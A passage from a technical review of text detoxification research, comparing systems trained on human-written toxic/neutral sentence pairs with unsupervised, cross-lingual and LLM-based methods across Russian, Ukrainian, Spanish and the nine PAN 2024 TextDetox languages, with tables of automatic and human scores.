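The human scores clearly separate the systems trained on pairs from the rest. Apart from the adversarial entry, the weakest system trained on pairs scored 0.45, while RoBERTa-replace and Delete scored 0.17 and 0.16. On J, however, ruGPT3-filter was only 0.04 ahead of RoBERTa-replace. ruGPT3-filter used the same family of models as detoxGPT, which had lost to Delete after training on 200 pairs. Trained on thousands of pairs, filtered to remove doubtful ones, ruGPT3-filter beat Delete easily.

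Even with parallel data, the results depended on the model. Dementieva trained three sizes of ruGPT3 on the Russian pairs, and they scored a J of 0.41 to 0.43, hardly better than Delete and below the 0.47 of a Russian CondBERT. The ruT5-base model reached 0.56 on the same pairs, although in English T5 had performed poorly and BART well.

The gap in human ratings also has a different main cause in Russian. In English, CondBERT removed toxicity but lost the meaning, whereas in Russian, RoBERTa-replace mostly failed to remove the toxicity. Multiplying RoBERTa-replace's three scores, as for the English systems, gives 0.43 × 0.62 × 0.79 = 0.21. With the ruT5 baseline's score for non-toxicity, this would rise to 0.39, but with the baseline's score for meaning, it would rise only to 0.28.

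This is probably a weakness of that entry and not of masked replacement in Russian generally. In the 2021 study, the better CondBERT scored 0.76 for non-toxicity and 0.53 for meaning. There seem to be no separate human ratings of CondBERT on the competition's test set. Dementieva's thesis lists ratings under CondBERT's name, but they are identical to those of RoBERTa-replace, whose automatic scores are quite different from CondBERT's.

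### Editing word by word, with pairs

One entry edited individual words and still did well. Gusev (2022), in *Russian Texts Detoxification with Levenshtein Editing*, calls the system LEWIP. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other, and LEWIP learns to predict such edits. Here is how it would use an invented pair, "this stupid rule helps nobody" and "this bad rule helps nobody":

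1. A program compares the two sentences and labels each word of the toxic one with "keep", "delete", "replace" or "insert". Here "stupid" gets "replace" and the other words get "keep".
2. A Russian BERT model, the tagger, trains to predict these labels from the toxic sentence alone.
3. A ruT5 model, the filler, gets the toxic sentence together with "this ___ rule helps nobody" and trains to produce "bad".

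Both the tagger and the filler learned from pairs. The original training of T5 models includes filling gaps, but Gusev trained this one further on the words people had chosen in those pairs. The method is based on LEWIS, an earlier system that had no human-written pairs and used masked models to generate its own.

Gusev also trained ordinary seq2seq models on the same pairs and had crowd workers compare them with LEWIP on 200 test sentences. The workers judged that 94.5% of LEWIP's outputs were non-toxic and 81.5% kept the meaning, against 81% and 85% for the seq2seq model built on the same ruT5. LEWIP's lead in non-toxicity was smaller in the official human ratings, at 82.4% against 79.1% for the organisers' ruT5 baseline. It scored lower than the baseline on meaning (79.1% against 82.2%) and fluency (84.6% against 92.5%), and 58.2% of its outputs were acceptable overall, compared with 60.6%.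 Gusev concludes that editing works at least as well as full generation. The automatic scores support this, but the official human ratings suggest that editing works only nearly as well.

For 27% of the test sentences, the tagger either marked only deletions or left the text unchanged, and the filler never ran. Gusev found that most mistakes came from the filler. In one, a crude complaint that carpenters in Russia were bad became "the carpenters in Russia", which lost the criticism.

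LEWIP and RoBERTa-replace both mark words and then fill the gaps, yet people accepted 58% of LEWIP's outputs and 17% of RoBERTa-replace's. LEWIP was trained on thousands of pairs showing which words people change and what they write instead. The systems came from different teams and used different models, so the pairs may not account for the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that word-by-word editing is not what limits the unsupervised systems.

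### Inflected insults

Russian grammar makes both parts of that job harder without pairs. Nouns change their endings with case and number, so the mild insult *durak* ("fool") has ten forms, including *duraka*, *durakom* and *durakami*, where English has "fool" and "fools". Adjectives also change with gender, and verbs have their own endings. Obscene roots combine freely with prefixes and suffixes to form new words. As a result, a Russian word list can grow to 141,000 entries and still have gaps.

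A program can instead reduce each word to its dictionary form and look that up, so that one entry covers all ten forms of *durak*. Dementieva and colleagues did this in 2021. This method doesn't help with newly coined insults or careless typing. The Delete program twice left an ordinary insult in place where the writer had omitted the space after the full stop, apparently because it read the insult and the next word as one.

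In the competition, people judged only 39% of Delete's outputs non-toxic, compared with 78.5% in English. Inflection is probably part of the reason, but no experiment has isolated its effect.

Replacing a word can also break grammatical agreement. In the invented sentence *eta dura prishla* ("this fool came", about a woman), the obvious neutral replacement for *dura* is *chelovek*, "person", which is grammatically masculine. Using it means changing the other two words as well, to *etot chelovek prishol*. A system that replaces only the insult has to find a feminine noun in the right case or produce bad grammar. A seq2seq model writes the whole sentence, so it can change all three words.

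The Russian version of CondBERT also left fragments of words in its output. It cut the vulgar insult at the end of "I'm adding you to the list of ..." to its first syllable, *do*, and in another sentence it cut *vasha* ("your") to *va*. BERT models split less common words into pieces, and CondBERT seems to have removed some pieces and left others. Long inflected words give it more chances to do this.

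*MultiParaDetox* later tested CondBERT in Russian with a multilingual BERT, and its J fell to 0.35, below Delete's 0.41. A multilingual BART trained on the Russian pairs reached 0.49.

### How the gap compares with English

The ruT5-base baseline provides the fairest Russian figure for a model trained on pairs, because its developers did not select its outputs by J. The table shows its lead over the simpler systems alongside that of the English BART model. The masked replacement systems are RoBERTa-replace in Russian and CondBERT in English.

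| Lead of the model trained on pairs | Russian, J | Russian, people | English, J | English, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| over Delete | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| over masked replacement | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.61 |

In both languages, the gap is several times larger in human ratings of masked replacement than on J. If the comparison is with the Russian CondBERT instead, the lead on J is 0.09. This figure is uncertain because Dementieva's thesis reports a J of 0.47 for CondBERT in one table and 0.42 in another, with almost the same component scores.

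The smaller gaps in human ratings for Russian in the table do not show that pairs help less in that language, because the evaluations differed. Crowd workers rated the Russian outputs and language researchers the English ones, on different kinds of sentences. For the automatic scores, the Russian fluency classifier was trained to recognise sentences that a program had scrambled, while the English one was trained on judgments of grammar. The Russian toxicity classifier also rated 24% of the unchanged inputs as non-toxic, against 2% in English, which leaves systems less room to improve on the unchanged text.

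Unlike the English ratings, the Russian ratings include a score for the human rewrites. The ruT5 baseline scored 0.61, already close to the 0.65 of the crowd workers whose rewrites it had learned from.

But the Russian experiments did not include a steered paraphraser like ParaGeDi. In English, people accepted more than twice as many rewrites from ParaGeDi as from CondBERT, so a Russian version might also have narrowed the gap.

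## Spanish, Ukrainian and transfer from another language's pairs

English and Russian have thousands of human-written pairs each. TextDetox, the research project behind most of the multilingual datasets, lists 15 languages with any pairs. For other languages, the practical alternative to an unsupervised system is one that uses another language's pairs, usually English ones. Results from this kind of transfer are mixed. On J, the better transfer methods beat masked replacement in Russian but not in English. In Ukrainian, a model trained on translated English pairs scored 0.31, compared with 0.51 for one trained on native pairs and 0.21 for the best unsupervised system.

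### Four ways to borrow pairs

Suppose that a developer wants a Ukrainian rewriter and has only English pairs.

1. **Back-translation.** Translate each toxic Ukrainian sentence into English, rewrite it with a BART trained on the English pairs and translate the result back. Every sentence passes through a translator twice.
2. **Translated pairs.** Translate both sides of the English pairs into Ukrainian and train a rewriter on the result. The translator does its work once, before training.
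3. **Zero-shot transfer.** Take a multilingual model such as mBART or mT5, train it on the English pairs and then give it Ukrainian sentences. This works only if the model represents Ukrainian and English insults in much the same way.
4. **Adapters.** Do the same, but freeze the multilingual model and train only a small added layer.

Ordinary training on English pairs changes all of a model's weights, including those it needs for writing Ukrainian. An adapter is meant to prevent this damage. In the simplest version, it sits between the encoder and the decoder:

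y = Decoder(Adapter(Encoder(x))), with Adapter(h) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁ · h)

Here h is the encoder's output, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training changes only the matrices W₁ and W₂. Another version has a separate adapter for each language. *Toxicity Classification in Ukrainian* (2024) describes this version for the related task of detecting toxic text. After training on English, the developer swaps the English adapter for a Ukrainian one.

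### Zero-shot transfer between English and Russian

In *Exploring Cross-lingual Textual Style Transfer with Large Multilingual Language Models*, Moskovskiy, Dementieva and Panchenko (2022) trained mT5 and mBART on 18,777 English pairs, 5,058 Russian pairs or a mixture of the two, and tested them in both languages. The table gives the best J for each kind of training.

| System | Russian | English |
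|---|---|---|
| Trained on pairs in the test language | **0.475** | 0.617 |
| Trained on pairs in both languages | 0.449 | **0.657** |
| CondBERT | 0.422 | 0.620 |
| Delete | 0.364 | 0.460 |
| Back-translation | 0.348 | 0.415 |
| Zero-shot transfer | 0.202 | 0.299 |

Zero-shot transfer did far worse than Delete, a method that deletes rude words, and back-translation also did worse than Delete in both languages. Moskovskiy and colleagues concluded that a model has to be trained on pairs in the language it will rewrite.

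They attributed the failure to the models returning the input almost unchanged. The scores don't fit that explanation, because the best zero-shot model for Russian had a SIM of only 0.40, an STA of 0.92 and a fluency of only 0.55. Its output was evidently inoffensive, often ungrammatical and mostly unrelated to the input, so training on English had probably damaged its Russian.

They also tried adapters, one for each language, which they trained on 5 million news sentences. These models did copy the input.

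### Better results with adapters and back-translation

A year later, in *Exploring Methods for Cross-lingual Text Style Transfer*, Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2023) used the same pairs to test more routes and translation systems. They also replaced several of the scorers, which lowered Delete's J in Russian from 0.364 to 0.210, so the two studies' scores are not comparable.

The more successful adapter model started from an mBART with extra training on translation and paraphrasing. The other adapter model used M2M100, a translation model for 100 languages. The "multitask" model was trained on translated pairs, original pairs, paraphrases and ordinary translations together.

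| System | Russian J | English J |
|---|---|---|
| ruT5 or BART, pairs in the test language | **0.453** | **0.458** |
| mBART, pairs in the test language | 0.392 | 0.418 |
| Back-translation | 0.347 | 0.324 |
| Multitask | 0.320 | 0.312 |
| mBART with adapter | 0.303 | 0.315 |
| Translated pairs | 0.257 | 0.354 |
| M2M100 with adapter | 0.160 | 0.186 |
| CondBERT | 0.247 | 0.362 |
| Delete | 0.210 | 0.308 |

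In Russian, every route except the M2M100 adapter beat both unsupervised systems, though translated pairs did so only narrowly. Back-translation closed about half of the gap between CondBERT and ruT5. In English, no route beat CondBERT, so the paper's statement that the mBART adapter outperforms all unsupervised baselines is true only for Russian.

CondBERT is much weaker in Russian, which makes it easier to beat there. Transfer into Russian could also draw on almost four times as many pairs as transfer into English. (The English multitask score may be wrong, because its similarity and fluency figures are identical to the Russian ones.)

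Three annotators fluent in both languages then rated 50 outputs from each of the best systems:

| System | Non-toxic | Same meaning | Fluent | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian: ruT5, Russian pairs | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 | **0.82** |
| Russian: mBART with adapter, English pairs | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Russian: back-translation, English pairs | 0.78 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| English: BART, English pairs | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.00 | **0.90** |
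| English: back-translation, Russian pairs | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| English: mBART with adapter, Russian pairs | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.42 |

The adapter did surprisingly well in Russian. It trailed ruT5 by only five sentences out of 50, too few to tell which is better, and was far ahead of back-translation, although back-translation had scored higher on J. In English, both borrowing methods were far behind native pairs.

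Nobody rated the outputs of CondBERT or Delete in this study. In the RUSSE-2022 competition, people accepted only 17% of the outputs from masked replacement, but they also accepted only 61% from a ruT5 model, so this study probably had more lenient raters or easier sentences. That alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 17% and 72%, so borrowed English pairs probably produce better Russian rewrites than masked replacement.

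### Where translation goes wrong

Back-translation lost the meaning of 44% of the Russian sentences. Dementieva and colleagues put this down to Russian toxic expressions that are hard to translate precisely into English. Their sample translations show several kinds of error:

- One system turned the wish that some scum would get life in prison into "I want them to sit down for life." Russian uses the verb for sitting down to mean going to prison.
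- Google's translator turned English advice to keep "nuts" out and get things done into Russian advice to stay away from edible nuts and produce excrement.
- A profane exclamation that a man had been shot came out in Russian as a statement that he was the one shooting.
- A Russian outburst that called someone a creature and a coward became a much cruder English insult.

Some of the damage is visible in the finished rewrites. One Russian writer used an obscene insult to complain about the kind of people who get certain rights. Rewriting the comment by way of English turned the insult into "They're not cute."

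Translators also tend to soften toxic text. In *From One to Many*, Pozzobon, Lewis and colleagues (2024) translated 1,000 toxic English comments into other languages and back. Perspective's toxicity scores fell in every target language except Portuguese, and for most languages they fell again after translation back into English. Perspective's strictness varies by language, so comparing the original English with the back-translated English is more reliable.

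Softening does more harm to translated training pairs than to back-translation, where the output should be milder than the input anyway. If the translator drops the swearword from the toxic side, the two sides become nearly identical and the model learns to copy its input. The pairs also lack the swearwords that people use in the target language. This fits the 2023 results, in which the Russian model trained on translated pairs kept the meaning well but had an STA of only 0.43, against 0.74 for ruT5.

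The best translator for back-translation can be the worst for translating training pairs. Back-translation into Russian reached a J of 0.347 with Yandex's system, compared with 0.258 for the weakest translator. When Dementieva and colleagues used Yandex to translate the training pairs instead, J was 0.228, the lowest of the three systems they tried.

The first of the two translations, from Russian into English, may make detoxification less effective. In a further experiment, BART rewrote toxic English sentences and Yandex translated the results into Russian, and 77.5% of the outputs passed as non-toxic. When the sentences started in Russian and had to be translated into English first, only 60.1% passed. The test sentences differed, so this comparison is only suggestive, but BART may well fail to detect insults that have been mistranslated.

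Translation systems have improved since then. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers 1,600 languages, reports that its systems reliably preserve the toxicity of the source text. But its test flags only translations that are more toxic than the original, so it would miss any that soften it.

### Collecting pairs in Ukrainian and Spanish

The alternative is to collect native pairs. *MultiParaDetox* describes how its researchers adapted the three ParaDetox crowd tasks to a new language:

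1. Take toxic sentences from a labelled collection. If there isn't one, search ordinary text for rude words, and keep only sentences in which these make up less than half of the words.
2. Translate the instructions by machine and have native speakers correct them.
3. Admit only workers who pass a language test, and adapt the training and control questions.

Ukrainian had no labelled collection, so the researchers searched tweets for obscene words. Of the 2,700 sentences they and found, 2,122 (79%) got an acceptable rewrite. In Spanish, where some of the sentences came from a hate speech dataset, 337 of 720 did (47%). The 4,661 Ukrainian rewrites cost $849, or about $0.40 per usable sentence, and the 565 Spanish rewrites cost $278, or about $0.82 per usable sentence. The Russian equivalent was $0.10. Native speakers checked 100 pairs per language and found fewer than 10% unsuitable.

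The researchers trained mBART on each set and compared it with the usual unsupervised systems, an mBART trained on translated English pairs, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 given only an instruction.

| System | Ukrainian J | Spanish J | Russian J |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBART, native pairs | **0.511** | 0.239 | **0.492** |
| mBART, translated English pairs | 0.309 | 0.217 | 0.333 |
| Llama 2, instruction only | 0.210 | **0.269** | 0.195 |
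| Delete | 0.134 | 0.121 | 0.410 |
| CondBERT | 0.095 | 0.075 | 0.349 |
| Duplicate | 0.053 | 0.195 | 0.247 |
| Human rewrites | 0.523 | 0.224 | 0.484 |
| Native pairs minus best unsupervised system | +0.301 | −0.030 | +0.082 |

*MultiParaDetox* concludes that models trained on native pairs perform much better than the unsupervised baselines. The table supports this for Ukrainian, but each of the three gaps should be examined more closely.

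In Ukrainian, Delete did badly only on fluency. Its STA was 0.872, the same as for the human rewrites, and its SIM was 0.944, but its fluency was 0.163. The published Ukrainian and Spanish J scores are the products of the three averages, so with mBART's fluency of 0.725, Delete would have had a J of 0.60, higher than mBART's.

Part of the problem was Delete's crude implementation, which removed obscene strings even from inside other words. The Ukrainian spelling of *rebyatki* ("guys") contains one, so Delete turned it into the meaningless *ryatki*. Delete's STA was high partly because the researchers had selected the toxic tweets with the same list of obscene words that Delete used.

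Llama 2 came first in Spanish, but that result means very little. Its STA was 0.949 and its fluency a perfect 1, but its SIM was only 0.284. In one case, it was given a crude request to leave a friend alone and responded with a lecture in English about derogatory language. The researchers call its Spanish output random. Excluding Llama 2, mBART led Delete by 0.118 but the unchanged input by only 0.044. The published percentages are all consistent with a test set of 118 sentences, so a handful of sentences could account for the 0.044 lead.

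The Russian gap is unreliable for a different reason. The SIM and fluency of the mBART trained on Russian pairs, 0.750 and 0.781, match those of the Russian mBART in the 2023 study, while its STA and J are each exactly 0.100 higher. This looks like a copying error. If the scores were copied from the 2023 study, they aren't comparable with Delete's 0.410, because that study used different scorers.

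Native pairs beat translated ones in all three languages, mainly because the models trained on translations left more toxicity in their output. In Ukrainian, those models had an STA of 0.506, against 0.759 for models trained on native pairs. In Spanish, a few hundred native sentences worked at least as well as a translated English set many times larger.

Training on human-labelled Ukrainian text also worked best for detecting toxicity in Ukrainian, and cross-lingual transfer alone was weaker, according to the summary in *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages*. That held even though back-translation should be easier for detection than for rewriting, since the English classifier returns a label and nothing has to be translated back into Ukrainian.

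### Four hundred pairs per language

With much smaller training sets, the advantage of native pairs over unsupervised methods largely disappeared. *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* added German, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi and Amharic to the four existing languages. It used 1,000 pairs per language, 400 for training and 600 for testing. One mBART was trained on all nine training sets together, and another on 400 English pairs translated into the other languages. The fluency component of J is ChrF1, which measures overlap with a human rewrite.

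| Language | mBART, native pairs | mBART, translated pairs | Back-translation | Delete | CondBERT | Native pairs minus best unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.339 | 0.443 | 0.506 | 0.447 | 0.278 | −0.108 |
| Spanish | 0.289 | 0.315 | 0.275 | 0.319 | 0.347 | −0.058 |
| German | 0.409 | 0.392 | 0.233 | 0.362 | 0.310 | +0.047 |
| Chinese | 0.068 | 0.083 | 0.027 | 0.175 | 0.067 | −0.107 |
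| Arabic | 0.397 | 0.365 | 0.206 | 0.456 | 0.337 | −0.059 |
| Hindi | 0.171 | 0.142 | 0.104 | 0.105 | 0.033 | +0.066 |
| Ukrainian | 0.345 | 0.343 | 0.201 | 0.328 | 0.316 | +0.017 |
| Russian | 0.321 | 0.359 | 0.223 | 0.255 | 0.224 | +0.066 |
| Amharic | 0.204 | 0.178 | 0.075 | 0.270 | 0.003 | −0.066 |

Training on native pairs beat the best unsupervised system in only four of the nine languages. On average, Delete scored 0.302 and the mBART trained on native pairs scored 0.282. Back-translation scored lower than Delete in all eight languages other than English, though by only 0.001 in Hindi.

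This reflects the training more than the value of pairs. After training on 400 examples per language, mBART still left much of the toxicity, with an STA of 0.49 in English and 0.46 in Ukrainian. English allows a direct check, because the "back-translation" entry there presumably involves no translation and is just the BART trained on the full ParaDetox set. It scored 0.506 on the same sentences. ChrF1 also favours systems that change little. The unchanged German input got 0.81 on it, while back-translation, which rewords the whole sentence, got 0.37.

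Native and translated pairs also gave similar results. Native pairs gave higher scores in five languages, but translated pairs had the slightly higher average, 0.291. With mT0, another multilingual model, translated pairs were clearly better on average, at 0.261 against 0.168 for native pairs.

GPT-4 did better than either mBART. With a few example pairs in the prompt, it averaged 0.324. The researchers then tried a form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model works through intermediate steps before it answers:

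1. GPT-4 describes the toxic sentence by features such as its tone and level of toxicity.
2. A clustering program, which has already sorted each language's sentences into three groups by these features, finds the group that fits. One English group is mostly vulgar, another condescending and a third casual.
3. GPT-4 rewrites the sentence with a description of the group and a sample rewrite from it in the prompt.

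This raised J in seven languages, including Spanish (from 0.422 to 0.447) and Ukrainian (from 0.460 to 0.503), but the average rose only to 0.331. In English, J fell from 0.475 to 0.326. English STA was almost perfect, at 0.985, but similarity dropped from 0.865 to 0.682. Delete beat both versions in Chinese, Arabic and Amharic, even though both had example pairs to work from.

### How insults differ between languages

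The same researchers used GPT-4 to identify the toxic words in all the pairs and describe how people had removed them. Native speakers checked the word lists. Words for "idiot" and the common obscenities appear in nearly every language. Comparisons with animals are more common in Hindi and Amharic, while people use words for gay men as insults in Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese. German commenters make up puns about refugees. A model learns little about these language-specific insults from English pairs.

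Some toxic phrases don't have a short neutral equivalent. A Chinese word that literally means "licking dog" refers to someone who fawns on a person who isn't interested, and a person rewrote it as "someone who gives one-sidedly." People rephrased 84% of toxic phrases in Chinese and 71% in Russian instead of deleting them, but only 26% in Spanish.

*Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* attributes Delete's strong results in Chinese, Arabic and Amharic to these differences. It argues that toxic text in those languages needs rephrasing, which the models do badly, so plain deletion beats them. That explanation doesn't fit the figures well. Amharic rewriters deleted as often as they rephrased. Russian rewriters rephrased far more than Arabic ones, yet both mBART models beat Delete in Russian.

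In Chinese, the scorer may be a large part of the problem. The toxicity classifier labeled only 27% of the human rewrites non-toxic, and GPT-4 rated 45% of them highly toxic, the same share as for the originals. Hindi has a similar problem, since the classifier labeled 37% of its human rewrites non-toxic. The gaps for these two languages are therefore the least trustworthy of the nine.

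## Nine languages: the PAN 2024 shared task

Those nine test sets come from a 2024 competition at PAN, a series of contests in text analysis, where people also rated the outputs. In these ratings, models trained on pairs had mixed results. Deleting the words on a list scored 0.560 on average, slightly more than an mT5 model that the organisers had trained on 400 pairs per language, which scored 0.541. But the team SmurfCat trained a related model on almost 75,000 pairs and scored 0.741.

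### Two phases and four baselines

The competition's web page, *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2024* (PAN, 2024), says the organisers wanted to recreate the usual shortage of parallel data. So in the development phase they gave teams pairs in English and Russian, but only toxic sentences in the other seven languages. The page recommended CondBERT and ParaGeDi as strong unsupervised methods.

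For the test phase, Dementieva and colleagues released 400 pairs in each of the nine languages and asked the teams to rewrite another 600 toxic sentences per language. In English and Russian, teams could also train on the older, much larger sets of pairs. Seventeen teams entered the final human evaluation. Most used pairs, either to train a model or to give examples in a prompt, and none seems to have used CondBERT or ParaGeDi.

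The organisers provided four baselines: Duplicate, Delete, an mT5-XL trained on all 3,600 released pairs, and a back-translation system. The back-translation system relies on a BART trained on English pairs, so PAN's web page, which calls it cross-lingual transfer, is more accurate than the organisers' paper, which calls it unsupervised.

Human raters gave back-translation a low average score of 0.411. It scored 0.726 in English, where BART presumably rewrote the sentences without translating them, but only 0.226 in Ukrainian and 0.221 in Russian. In those two languages it almost always removed the toxicity but kept the meaning in only 23% of sentences.

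### What the raters judged

For each system, crowd workers judged 100 rewrites per language in three separate tasks:

- **Toxicity:** a worker sees the original and the rewrite in random order and picks the more offensive one. The rewrite gets 1 if the worker picks the original, 0.5 if neither is more offensive and 0 if the rewrite is worse.
- **Meaning:** a worker says whether the two texts have a similar sense.
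- **Fluency:** workers rate each text on its own as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The rewrite gets 1 if it rates at least as well as the original, and 0 otherwise.

Dementieva and colleagues write that they combined the three scores with the same per-sentence formula as the automatic J, but the published joint scores are products of the three averages.

These questions are lenient. A rewrite only has to be less offensive than the original, and raters don't penalize bad grammar if the original was equally bad. This leniency helps Delete a great deal. In the English ParaDetox evaluation, raters found only 36.5% of its outputs fluent, and its joint score was 0.21. At PAN 2024, its English outputs scored 0.88 for fluency and 0.470 overall.

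An unchanged copy of the input should get 0.5 for toxicity and 1 for both meaning and fluency, so its joint score would be 0.5. Nobody rated the Duplicate baseline, but one team's Chinese entry hardly changed its input, so it provides a rough check. It scored 0.511 for toxicity and 1.0 for meaning, as expected, but only 0.730 for fluency. Nearly identical texts should have tied, so the Chinese fluency ratings must have been rather inconsistent. Still, an average joint score of 0.54 or 0.56 is poor, only slightly better than the score expected for leaving the text unchanged.

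### A word list against 400 pairs per language

The table shows the human joint scores:

| Language | Delete | mT5 baseline | SmurfCat | Human rewrites | SmurfCat minus Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.470 | 0.677 | 0.832 | 0.885 | +0.362 |
| Spanish | 0.551 | 0.472 | 0.726 | 0.794 | +0.175 |
| German | 0.574 | 0.635 | 0.697 | 0.715 | +0.123 |
| Chinese | 0.426 | 0.435 | 0.598 | 0.925 | +0.172 |
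| Arabic | 0.649 | 0.627 | 0.819 | 0.823 | +0.170 |
| Hindi | 0.653 | 0.601 | 0.683 | 0.965 | +0.030 |
| Ukrainian | 0.598 | 0.416 | 0.840 | 0.902 | +0.242 |
| Russian | 0.491 | 0.399 | 0.760 | 0.797 | +0.269 |
| Amharic | 0.629 | 0.608 | 0.715 | 0.852 | +0.086 |
| **Average** | **0.560** | **0.541** | **0.741** | **0.851** | **+0.181** |

Delete beat the mT5 baseline in six languages: Spanish, Arabic, Hindi, Ukrainian, Russian and Amharic. Most of the differences are small, though, and a score based on 100 sentences can easily be off by 0.05 or more. Only mT5's lead in English (0.21) and Delete's lead in Ukrainian (0.18) are too large to explain by chance.

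The automatic J scores ranked the two systems in the opposite order, with 0.315 for mT5 and 0.302 for Delete. They matched the raters' ranking of the two in only three of the nine languages.

Averaging each of the three human scores over the nine languages shows where the systems differ:

| System | Less toxic | Same meaning | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| mT5 baseline | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
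| SmurfCat | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

The mT5 baseline removed toxicity much better than Delete but often lost the meaning. It kept the meaning in only 44% of Russian sentences and 48% of Ukrainian ones. CondBERT and ParaGeDi also often lost the meaning in the English ParaDetox comparison, whereas BART kept it.

Differences in pre-training are probably part of the explanation. Before fine-tuning, BART already copies its input, so it only has to learn what to change. mT5 was pre-trained to output only the missing pieces of a text, so it had to learn from 3,600 pairs in nine languages both how to reproduce a sentence and how to detoxify it. Delete avoids this problem because it leaves words that aren't on its list unchanged.

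*Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* trained mBART on the same 3,600 pairs, and it failed in the opposite way. In English, its outputs stayed closer to the input than mT5's, with an automatic similarity of 0.93 against 0.87, but only about half passed as non-toxic, compared with 68% for mT5. A few hundred pairs per language were too few to teach either model both to remove toxicity and to preserve meaning.

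Delete also works better in some languages than in others because human rewriters delete more often in those languages. In the same paper's analysis of the human rewrites, deletion made up the smallest shares of edits in Chinese (14%), Russian (23%) and English (27%), the three languages in which raters also scored Delete lowest. In Hindi and Amharic, people deleted in 47% and 45% of cases, and Delete scored above 0.6. Spanish doesn't fit so well, since people deleted even more there (60%) but Delete scored only 0.551.

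However, training on 400 pairs per language can beat a word list. A participant called Yekaterina29 also trained mT5-XL on the released pairs and scored 0.639, beating Delete in every language except Chinese and Amharic. Another team, nlp_enjoyers, trained an mT5 on them and scored 0.524. These two scores differ by several times the gap between Delete and the official baseline, so whether the pairs appear to help can depend on how a team trains the model.

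### What SmurfCat added

SmurfCat came first on automatic J and second in the human ratings. On average, it kept the meaning about as often as Delete did and removed slightly more toxicity than the mT5 baseline. In *SmurfCat at PAN 2024 TextDetox*, Rykov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2024) describe how they built the system.

They began with more data. Google's translator turned 19,700 English pairs into each of the other eight languages. Many toxic sentences came out neutral and some neutral ones came out toxic, so they kept a pair only if

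- each translated sentence had a similarity of at least 0.8 to the English original;
- a classifier gave the toxic side a toxicity score of at least 0.9;
- the same classifier gave the neutral side at most 0.1.

The filter kept about a quarter of the translated pairs, 40,500 in all, including 7,555 in Spanish and only 1,323 in Amharic. It removed the pairs in which the translator had softened the toxic text.

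Rykov and colleagues added 19,700 English pairs, 11,100 Russian pairs and the 3,600 pairs released by the organisers, bringing the total to 74,900. They trained mT0-XL on all of them. This model has 3.7 billion weights and is a version of mT5 further trained to follow instructions in many languages, so unlike plain mT5 it had already been trained to write complete answers.

For each sentence, the system generates ten candidates, keeps five and picks the one with the highest product of similarity and non-toxicity. It measures these with the same two models the organisers used for the automatic SIM and STA scores, which gave it an advantage on J.

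The last step was preference tuning with a method called ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation). For each toxic sentence x, the best candidate by that product became the preferred rewrite y⁺, and the others became rejected rewrites y⁻. For a demand to be given the name of a store or else be left alone, put crudely, the preferred rewrite ended with "or go away" and the rejected one dropped the ultimatum. ORPO reduces the loss

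L = −log P(y⁺ | x) − β · log [r / (1 + r)]

Here r is the odds of the preferred rewrite divided by the odds of the rejected one, and the odds of a rewrite are P / (1 − P). P is averaged over tokens so that length doesn't matter. β was 0.1. The first term is the usual loss for training on pairs, with the model's own best output in place of a human rewrite. The second term falls as the model favours y⁺ more strongly over y⁻. Suppose the preferred rewrite has a probability of 0.6 and the rejected one 0.5. Their odds are 1.5 and 1, so r is 1.5 and the fraction is 0.6. If training lowers the rejected rewrite's probability to 0.2, r rises to 6 and the fraction to 0.86.

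ORPO raised the average J only from 0.515 to 0.523. The team also ran it on the toxic sentences of the test set. This requires no human rewrites, but it adapts the model to the sentences it will be scored on. Human raters did not score the version without ORPO, so ORPO's effect on human scores is unknown.

The extra data probably mattered more. When *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* trained an mT0 on only the 3,600 pairs, its average J was 0.168, far below SmurfCat's 0.515 before ORPO. The two studies used different settings and perhaps different model sizes, so the difference isn't all due to data. Using a larger model didn't improve SmurfCat's score. Its mT0 with 13 billion weights scored 0.500, but the team trained only a small set of added weights in that model, whereas it updated all the weights of mT0-XL.

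Two other teams that used mT0 came close in the human ratings. One trained the smaller mT0-large on filtered pairs from different combinations of languages and scored 0.723. The other used one mT0-XL model to generate synthetic pairs, trained a second on those and the human pairs, and scored 0.712.

SmurfCat's lead over Delete was largest in English, Russian and Ukrainian. Only English and Russian had thousands of native pairs, and the Russian pairs may have helped with Ukrainian, a closely related language. The number of translated pairs explains much less. German had 7,511 and a lead of only 0.12, while Chinese had 3,274 and a lead of 0.17. In Hindi the lead was 0.03, which is too small to be meaningful. SmurfCat's Hindi rewrites were nearly always less toxic than the originals, but they kept the meaning in only 71% of cases, compared with 97% for Delete.

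### Masked words in seven languages

One team took the competition's original premise seriously and built a system for the seven languages without large sets of pairs. Gangopadhyay, Khan and Jabeen (2024), in *Linguistic_Hygenist at PAN 2024 TextDetox*, describe a relative of CondBERT that works as follows:

1. Mask every word whose spelling is at least roughly 80% similar to an entry on the toxic word list. This catches some inflected forms and misspellings that Delete would miss.
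2. Mask further words that are much more common in toxic text than in neutral text. The measure is the log-odds ratio, log [p/(1 − p)] − log [q/(1 − q)], where p and q are the word's frequencies in toxic and neutral text.
3. Delete a mask at the beginning or end of the sentence, and merge neighbouring masks into one.
4. Get the three most probable fillers for each remaining mask from XLM-R, a multilingual masked language model. With n masks, this gives 3ⁿ candidate sentences.
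5. Choose the candidate whose embedding is closest to that of the toxic original.

Unlike CondBERT, the system doesn't penalise rude suggestions when it picks a replacement. It chooses the sentence closest to the toxic original, which could favour them.

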